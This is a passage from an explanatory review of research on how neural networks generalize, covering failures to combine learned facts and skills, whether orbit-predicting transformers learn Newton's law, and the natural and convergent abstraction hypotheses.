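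Sethi and colleagues varied how many colours each shape appeared with, while keeping the total at about 15,000 pictures. Accuracy on new combinations was near 40% with two colours per shape, although two would have been enough for a perfectly additive representation. Accuracy was between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more.

Models handled new combinations of familiar values better than new values. Those trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii up to about 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures didn't extend the range. An unfamiliar value of one property could also make a model get another property wrong, even when that property's value was familiar. When Sethi and colleagues requested positions outside the training range, a model trained on four properties drew the right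 shape only 32% of the time, though it always got the colour right. The model apparently represented colour, but not shape, separately from position.

Making a small network somewhat larger doesn't reliably help it combine familiar parts in new ways. On visual puzzles, *COGITAO* (2025) reports no significant gain on unseen combinations when transformers grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to leading models.

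### Facts that models know but fail to combine

Suppose a language model has learned that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cork. To answer "Where was Ann's mother born?", it must combine the two facts. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Beth is the bridge between the facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers on invented facts and on two-hop questions that combined some of them. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. To answer where Ann's mother was born, for example, a model would have to combine the fact that Ann's mother is Beth with the fact of Beth's birthplace. The models learned all the individual facts. They eventually answered new questions like this one correctly if Beth's birthplace had been the last step of a training question, even when no training question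 had used the fact about Ann's mother. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

The cause is where the network looks up facts. Its lower layers identify Ann's mother as Beth, which leaves the upper layers to find Beth's birthplace. But when the network learns that birthplace as an isolated fact, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only pass the answer on, so the upper layers never learn to find it. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the same parameters performed both steps. Accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially.

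Whether that repair works depends on the training data. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a similar transformer with repeated layers and an ordinary eight-layer transformer each correctly answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions whose bridge had never been used as a bridge in training. Zhang and Chen used only two to four combined sentences per fact, and they note that repeated layers can succeed when there are many more.

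They then built models that pass the bridge from the first round of processing to the second in the form of an ordinary word. When training scored only the final answers, two of the three versions answered almost all the questions. But when the models were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, the best version peaked at 78% on average and then got worse, though it could still recall both facts.

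Writing "Beth" before answering helps a model in a similar way, because the remaining question is then an ordinary one about Beth. Without written steps, even fairly large models have difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model three birth years, three statements each linking two people born in the same year, and a question about one birth year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models answered both component questions correctly but failed the combined question in up to 18% of cases.

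A language model that writes out its reasoning may still fail to combine skills it learned separately. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers on tasks involving lists, trees and other data structures. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while others practised sequences in which each operation used the result of the one before.

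Training on single operations often improved those operations but didn't reliably improve the sequences, while training on sequences improved the sequences and generally preserved or improved the single operations. The gap was widest on tasks that required working on several branches and then merging the results. All the models were nearly perfect on the single operations in these tasks, but the scores of those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task as the problems grew.

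This is partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each operation right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time. He and colleagues add that long tasks produce intermediate states that may never appear in practice on single operations. A model's scores on separate skills are therefore poor evidence that it can carry out a long task that uses them all.

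### What a new proof adds

Failures in small models don't set a limit for the most capable systems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

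No training set contained this proof, because nobody had found one. The proof is a counterexample to the general claim that neural networks can only repeat their training data.

The proof is much weaker evidence about the mechanism. Every formal proof is a composition, since it applies a fixed set of logical rules to definitions and earlier results. Claude might have combined known techniques in a new way, or it might have formed mathematical concepts that its training data lacked. Lean checks only the finished proof, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. Alpöge also contributed, and describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

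The proof is also compatible with the failures on two-hop questions, because those experiments allowed no written intermediate steps, while the proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified ran to 17 million lines. Mathematicians can also use Lean to reject a faulty proof before anyone relies on it. There is no such check when a classifier labels a blue square for the first time.

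## Does accurate prediction mean a network has found the underlying law?

A network can predict well because it has captured the structure that generated its data, or because it has found a substitute that gives the same answers on the training data. Astronomy illustrates the difference. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a gravitational force, which also explains tides and falling stones. Someone who knew only the ellipses could predict the planets' positions as well as Newton but could not use them to predict how a stone falls.

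### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this difference with an inductive bias probe, which gives a trained network a small set of new examples to learn from. Many rules fit those examples, so the network's answers on further cases show its inductive bias.

One test case is a walker on a line with up to five positions. The network first learns to predict the next move (left, right or stay) in long sequences of moves. The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 sequences, each with the label of the walker's final position. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

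Let $\phi(x)$ be the position that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ the fine-tuned network's answer. The probe measures

$$P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

The probe's first score is high if the network gives the same answer for sequences that end in the same place. The second score is high if the network often gives different answers for sequences that end in different places. Both scores matter because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect first score. For quantities that vary continuously, such as a planet's position and speed, the probe compares the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true values.

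### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline in which the planets don't move.

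The network did badly on the probe. After fine-tuning, it often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

The researchers also tested the force directly. Newton's law gives its size as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and its forces at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One contained a sine nested inside another sine, and another was

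$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the oracle learned from the same labels, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, so while these results show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, they don't show that the network computes nested cosines.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions alone can't reveal the size of the force. But the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test system, so the network only had to work out the distance. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a wrong formula, $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$.

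In a smaller test, three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, without being told that these values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor.

### Shortcuts that suit the training task

Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on task-specific heuristics, rules of thumb that work for the training task but not for others. Their evidence comes from the walker and the board game Othello. Networks trained on 20 million Othello games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. On the probe, networks were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards allowed the same moves. The walker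 experiment showed the same pattern for the middle positions on the line, which all allow the same three moves.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret than the orbit results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both learned to tell which player had more pieces, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. So training on games had taught the network something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

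### The reply in "From Kepler to Newton"

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because it lacked three general inductive biases.

**Smoothness in space.** The network represented each of the 7,000 bins by its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers started out random, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn the layout of space from examples. It learned the layout only roughly. When Liu and colleagues estimated the coordinates from these lists with a weighted sum, they got an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The force depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately from imprecise coordinates.

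In small experiments with $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the map's error followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

When the network represented positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins, small errors grew from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

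**Locality in time.** These two changes weren't enough to produce a representation of the force. Newton's law is local in time, since a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity, and the last two positions give both. For a star of mass $M$ at the origin and a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{\|\mathbf r_t\|^3}.$$

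Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activity reproduced the force and the ellipse's parameters.

| Positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network mainly represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, and given two, it mainly represented the force. The network that represented the ellipse made better long-range forecasts, because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that did not represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues did not recover a force law as an equation, and they acknowledge that their method finds only quantities the researcher already knows to look for.

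### Where the ellipse and the force disagree

Newton's law implies that a single planet orbiting a fixed star follows one of Kepler's ellipses. A model that fits ellipses perfectly and a model that calculates forces perfectly therefore agree on every orbit in the training data, however many orbits it contains.

Calculating a planet's path from the force and fitting an ellipse to its past positions give different predictions if something disturbs the planet. If a collision changes the planet's speed, two positions recorded afterward are enough to calculate the new path from the force. An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions will be wrong for some time, because most of those positions belong to the old orbit. A second, very heavy planet causes a similar problem, because the orbits are no longer exact ellipses. The force calculation can account for the second planet's pull with one more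 term, but the equation for an ellipse can't include it.

Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that represents the mechanism can handle radically new cases. Representing the mechanism would not be enough for their own network, because every star in its training data had the same mass ($GM=1$ in their units). In a new solar system whose star is four times as heavy, a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed $\sqrt{GM/r}=2$. Around the training star, anything at that distance moving faster than $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ escapes, so the force rule learned in training would wrongly predict that the planet leaves the solar system. An ellipse-fitter that infers both the shape of the orbit and the planet's speed along it from past positions would correctly continue the circle.

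Two positions aren't enough to work out the star's mass, because it takes at least three to show how strongly the path bends. The two-position limit therefore suits a world in which all stars have the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, they ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Whether the ellipse or the force generalizes better depends on what changes in the new setting, so knowing what changes is the first condition for a prediction.

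### Can the test destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning alters the network under test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal activity to the true force. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance harder to read from the deeper layers, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass.

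A weighted sum of the raw input positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so much of the force computation happened inside the network, but the result was only approximate. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, and the best formula that symbolic regression found combined a $1/r^2$ term with unexplained sine terms.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation where the networks predicted poorly, the correlation with the true internal energy was about 0.2 for the weighted sum but 0.71 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably taught the network the internal energy instead of measuring whether the network had already learned it.

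The two groups are partly answering different questions. Internò and colleagues show that the network contains information about the force, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the network relies on that information when learning a new task. The second question matters more for forecasting how a network will generalize, because information affects a network's answers only if the network uses it. But if fine-tuning erased the information, the fine-tuning results can't show whether the original network would have used it.

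### When does theory guarantee recovery?

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when training can recover the hidden variables that generated the data. Training can't do this without further assumptions. Suppose the hidden variables are two independent random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum and difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$, are also independent and have the same distribution. If the observations can be any function of the hidden variables, no amount of data will show whether they came from the original pair or from the scaled sum and difference.

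They solve this by assuming that the learner prefers simple rules. Every variable is either 1 or −1. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one product. The learner chooses the representation and the rules that use it so that their total degree is as low as possible.

The puzzle of "green" and "grue" from the first section is an example. Let $z_1$ be 1 before 2030 and −1 afterwards, and let $z_2$ be 1 for green and −1 for blue. The product $z_1z_2$ is 1 for grue and −1 for bleen. A learner could store $z_1$ and $z_2$, or $z_1$ and $z_1z_2$. Deciding whether something is green has degree 1 in the first vocabulary and degree 2 in the second, because $z_2=z_1\times(z_1z_2)$. For grue, the degrees are reversed.

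For a single task, Zhang and colleagues prove that learning a separate representation never lowers the total degree. Sharing a representation across many tasks can lower it, but if all possible tasks are equally likely, no representation has an advantage on average. Their main theorem assumes that tasks that are simple in the true generating variables get extra weight. Then, as the number of tasks grows, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers all of those variables, though their order and signs may differ.

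The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- The observations must determine the generating variables. Two positions of a planet don't determine the mass of its star.
- Every combination of the variables must occur in training. Nobody has yet seen an emerald after 2030, so the theorem doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle.
- The learner must find the solution with the lowest total degree over an unlimited number of tasks. Real training only approximates this.
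- The network's architecture must treat the same functions as simple. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mismatched architecture can lead to the wrong variables.
- Tasks must tend to be simple in the true variables, and the theorem even requires some tasks whose answers depend on those variables one at a time. This is hard to check without already knowing the variables.

One study tested the role of architecture by training transformers to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. In one transformer, linear and quadratic units, which suit the equations of motion, replaced some of the standard nonlinear ones. Both versions had almost no error in training, but the modified one was more accurate for unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

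A network can recover the variables that generated its data without finding the law. Liu and colleagues generated each orbit by randomly choosing an ellipse's size, elongation and orientation. The network that represented ellipses had therefore recovered these variables, and by Zhang and colleagues' definition it had learned the world model. But the force is part of the rule that turns those variables into positions.

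### Evidence that a network has captured a law

Test accuracy within the training distribution can't distinguish between two rules that make the same predictions throughout it, as in the example of the red squares and blue circles. To tell which rule the network follows, we need to test it on cases where the rules make different predictions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, built such cases for video generators. They trained six existing models to show how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling, without building in any equation of motion. In one test, they halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, which never happened in training. The best model, Wan, followed the true motion closely in 60 of 63 cases.

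They also tested whether the models reproduced a small effect that a simple approximation misses. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees, while the approximation gives the same time for both. The difference made up only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could miss it and still look accurate. After seeing two seconds of true motion, five of the six models reproduced the slowing. The slowing largely persisted when the researchers replaced those two seconds with a swing timed without the effect, so the models weren't simply copying the timing they were shown.

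Li and colleagues also trained two networks from scratch on the same videos, and the results are the clearest evidence here that a network that is more accurate in training can be worse elsewhere. On ordinary validation cases, the two networks' error was about half of Wan's. But Wan's lamps swung suitably faster or slower in all 36 tests with lengths outside the training range, compared with 14 to 18 tests for the other two. When a picture contained three hanging objects, the networks trained from scratch merged them into one.

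Failing a test doesn't prove that the law is missing, either. When Hunyuan, another of the six models, started from a single picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, it left the lamp motionless in mid-air. When it started from two seconds of motion ending in the same position, it made the lamp swing and slow correctly. The model could apply the law but couldn't work out the starting conditions from one picture.

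Another test is to change a physical constant. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that receives the strength of gravity as an input and stays accurate well outside the narrow range it was trained on. The results for orbits are weaker. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several transformers on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the predicted force directions with the true ones. The best transformer had an average cosine of 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and 0.41 when the star's mass doubled. A cosine of 0.41 corresponds to an error of about 66 degrees, although the force always points straight at the star. A different transformer made the most accurate ordinary forecasts.

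The strongest evidence that a network has found the law would combine such tests with evidence from inside the network. If researchers could find the encoded force, change it and see the predicted path bend as Newton's law requires, they would know that the network uses that force. Agreement between separately trained networks is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same substitute for the law. Each test rules out only the substitutes that would fail it. For example, a network given two positions could pass every test in which a planet is knocked off course and still fail when the star has a different mass.

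## Why might different learners form the same concepts?

Separately trained networks can agree because they have learned the same substitute for a law, or because there are only a few good ways to summarize the world and competent learners tend to find them. An abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters for predicting other things and drops the rest. Temperature, for example, summarizes the air in a room with one number and leaves out the positions and speeds of roughly $10^{27}$ molecules. If different learners form the same abstractions, a forecaster can use human concepts as a first guess at how an unfamiliar network will group new cases.

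### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes this agreement mainly to the world rather than to the learners. The researcher John Wentworth divided it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description.
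2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: many kinds of learner find and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but only its angle affects the rest of the gearbox. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, chaos soon makes their exact starting positions useless for prediction, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful because they don't change.

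Such examples support the first claim, but the other two don't follow from it. One comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. The success of science shows that useful abstractions exist, but rival schools within one science often use different concepts, which suggests that a subject can have several good sets of abstractions. Unless our abstractions are unique, an AI won't necessarily share them.

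Wentworth proposed simulating a physical system in detail, calculating which information persists at a distance, and checking whether people recognize that information as a familiar concept. Researchers could then train several kinds of learner on the simulation and see whether they learn the same concept. In 2021, the tools for doing this didn't exist.

### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner can be sure of expressing its latent in terms of another learner's. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both learners observe. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

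- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

In an example from the essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy of only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can identify them from either picture, and they account for everything the two pictures have in common.

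The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of whichever latent Bob uses.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. They are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes one value of Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

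Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows Bob to memorize all of $X_1$ without ever calculating Alice's concept, even though someone else could calculate it from what he has stored. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect learners to use natural latents anyway, though the theorem doesn't establish either. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that satisfies redundancy, which suits a learner that can't rely on any single input.

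### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side nearly satisfies redundancy, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the first, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of possible coins, and the uncertainty for those is about 1 bit, so the average over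 all coins is about 0.06 bits.

In the theorem's approximate form, the error bound is the sum of the errors in the conditions, with the redundancy error counted twice. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits, so a learner that uses the bias as its concept can approximately recover the concept of a learner that uses the majority side.

The reverse isn't true, because the majority side fails the mediation condition. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and you couldn't predict that from "mostly heads" alone.

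Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be approximately a natural latent if the parts are two batches of 500 rolls. The choice of parts matters because a single roll reveals almost nothing about the bias. The precision of the bias matters too. Carol can usually recover a coin's bias to the nearest tenth from either batch, but the batches are still dependent given such a coarse figure. Given the bias to the nearest thousandth, the batches are almost independent, but she can't determine the bias that precisely from either one. Two learners could therefore reasonably settle on different levels of precision.

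Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. The heights of fathers and their adult sons are correlated, but no informative quantity calculated from the father's height always equals one calculated from the son's. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey an exact constraint, such as having the same green lines, and are otherwise independent.

### When the predictions differ

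The premise that both learners make the same predictions is the weak point for forecasting, because learners that agree in training may disagree elsewhere. In the orbit experiments, one network represented a planet's ellipse and another represented the force on the planet. As long as the star's mass stays the same, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, so a description in one set of terms can be translated into the other. Around a heavier star, a planet on the same ellipse moves faster, so the old translation gives wrong answers.

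Even in training, real learners' predictions agree only approximately. Cifuentes (2026) studied this case mathematically in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A transducer is a model of the world that has hidden states, takes in actions and produces observations. If two learners both use the smallest possible linear transducer and their predictions are close enough, the difference between their internal structures is at most proportional to the difference between their predictions. A similar result holds for transducers whose next state is determined by the current state, the action and the observation.

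Without such restrictions, learners may not converge even when their predictions are identical. Cifuentes found simple patterns of behaviour that two transducers can both produce, even though their structures are so different that not even an approximate mapping links them. So whether two networks share concepts depends both on what they predict and on which kind of model training tends to produce. Experiments have found signs of the second kind of transducer inside neural networks, but Cifuentes knows of none that found the linear kind.

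### Why the months form a circle

A second mechanism, found in language, predicts the shape of a representation. In many language models, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often the names of months appear near each other in text.

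Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The derivation starts from a table that compares $P_{ij}$ with what chance would produce:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}.$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often. Word-embedding models such as word2vec represent each word $i$ as a list of numbers $w_i$. Earlier work had shown that training makes the product $w_i\cdot w_j$ match $M_{ij}$ about as closely as the length of the lists allows, so the table largely determines the representations.

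Suppose the entry for two months that are $d$ months apart depends only on $d$, and call it $c_d$. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. The table for the twelve months is circulant, like the table of similarities for the rotated digits, so its eigenvectors are waves around the year. The formula for the digits also gives the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of the wave with $k$ cycles per year.

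Each wave with $k$ from 1 to 5 comes as a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue. Together they give month $m$ the two coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\right).$$

For $k=1$, the twelve months lie on a circle, with neighbours 30 degrees apart. For $k=2$, they go round the circle twice.

When nearby months occur together more often than distant ones, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. This makes the circle prominent, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For example, if $c_0=1$ and the entry halves with each extra month of separation, the waves with one, two and three cycles per year have eigenvalues 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61.

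The same reasoning applies to concepts that don't repeat. If the entry for two years depends only on the time between them, the years form an open, rippled curve. If the entry for two places depends only on their distance, the representations vary slowly across the map, and weighted sums of a word's coordinates give good estimates of the place's latitude and longitude.

### Tests of the circle

Karkada and colleagues calculated word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and examined the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. The months formed a circle in both, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns passages of text into lists of numbers. All three showed the slow variation across the map that the theory predicts. The theory predicted the relative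 sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, partly because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real one has many.

They then tried to remove the circle by setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and lists of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order, although the theory so far would predict no circle.

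Other words had preserved the order of the months. "Ski" tends to occur near "December" and "beach" near "August", so the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. With $N$ seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, so erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly matters when $N$ is large. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

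In this model of the seasons, the time of year closely resembles a natural latent. The model assumes that words occur independently given the time of year, which is the mediation condition. The redundancy condition holds approximately if separate groups of seasonal words each reveal the time of year. The experiment therefore suggests why learners with different training data might form the same concept, since two learners could read different seasonal words and still learn the same calendar.

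Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the derivation to other symmetries. On a smaller Wikipedia text of 17 million words, they found that the interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in the table. The predicted positions of the months matched the learned ones with an average cosine of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.35.

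In 371 chorales by Bach, they found that how often two chords occur near each other stays roughly the same when both chords move up or down by the same amount, or when a mirror reflection turns major chords into minor ones. From this symmetry they derived the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys relate. The predicted positions of the 24 major and minor chords matched the learned ones with an average cosine of 0.98. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, showed the same circle.

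Storan and colleagues also explained why several language models represent stars and constellations roughly as they lie on the celestial sphere. Four stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 tokens, produced a weaker version of this arrangement, but 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no sign of the pattern their explanation requires. The researchers chose the guides from 24 astronomy books because the word frequencies in them already tracked positions in the sky, so the result shows that some text contains the pattern, but not that astronomical writing generally does. They add that many families of words have no such symmetry, so the theory makes no predictions about them.

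### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The convergent abstraction hypothesis (May 2026) is a weaker alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, learners form similar abstractions because their data, architectures and training pressures are similar. If any of these changes, the similarity between their abstractions may disappear.

Different learners forming the same concepts would be analogous to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, though their ancestors looked very different, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and evolved a different shape. The physics of water favours certain shapes, and an animal's ancestry limits which of them it can evolve.

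The circle of months fits both hypotheses, since the models all learned from human writing about a world with seasons. The irregularities that Karkada and colleagues found are more informative. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Gemma avoids this problem by using context, but it reads numbers one digit at a time, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as unusually similar. A learner that was trained on different text, or that read numbers differently, would represent years somewhat differently.

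These distortions are small, but agreement on ordinary cases can hide larger differences. An image classifier that labels photographs of apples correctly may label one "toaster" after a change to the pixels that a person barely notices. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers to give consistent answers when given a picture at several resolutions at once. The changes that fooled these classifiers were often meaningful to people. For example, the changes that got an elephant classified as a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes. The photographs alone hadn't been enough to produce a human-like concept of an elephant, and the classifier's design supplied part of what was missing.

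### The camera objection

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that different learners form the same concepts almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. If two systems with the same goals explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, the first may form the concept "blue", while the second probably won't.

The essay argues that goals also affect which concepts a learner forms. Suppose two systems can recolour the squares on a six-by-six board. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so "top half" is a useful concept for it. The other earns points for a white rim and a black centre, so it needs "rim" and "centre". If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that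 identical systems form identical concepts.

A reply posted below the essay agrees that the learners need mostly the same environment but disputes that they need the same senses or goals. Learners with very different senses converge only once they are capable enough. People can't see infrared light, for example, but it became a useful concept for them as their technology improved. A learner could manage without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, so nearly all highly capable learners should use them. Less capable learners use only some of them, and are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses or goals. Another comment points out that deafblind people come to use the same concepts as everyone else, and that some learn to understand speech by touch.

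The infrared example is better evidence that learners would converge on wavelength than that they would converge on "blue". A capable system with a black-and-white camera could put filters in front of the lens and discover that light has different wavelengths. But the boundary between blue and green depends partly on human eyes and languages, so the system would have to study people to find it. One commenter similarly distinguishes distance, which any capable learner needs, from the metre, which is a human convention.

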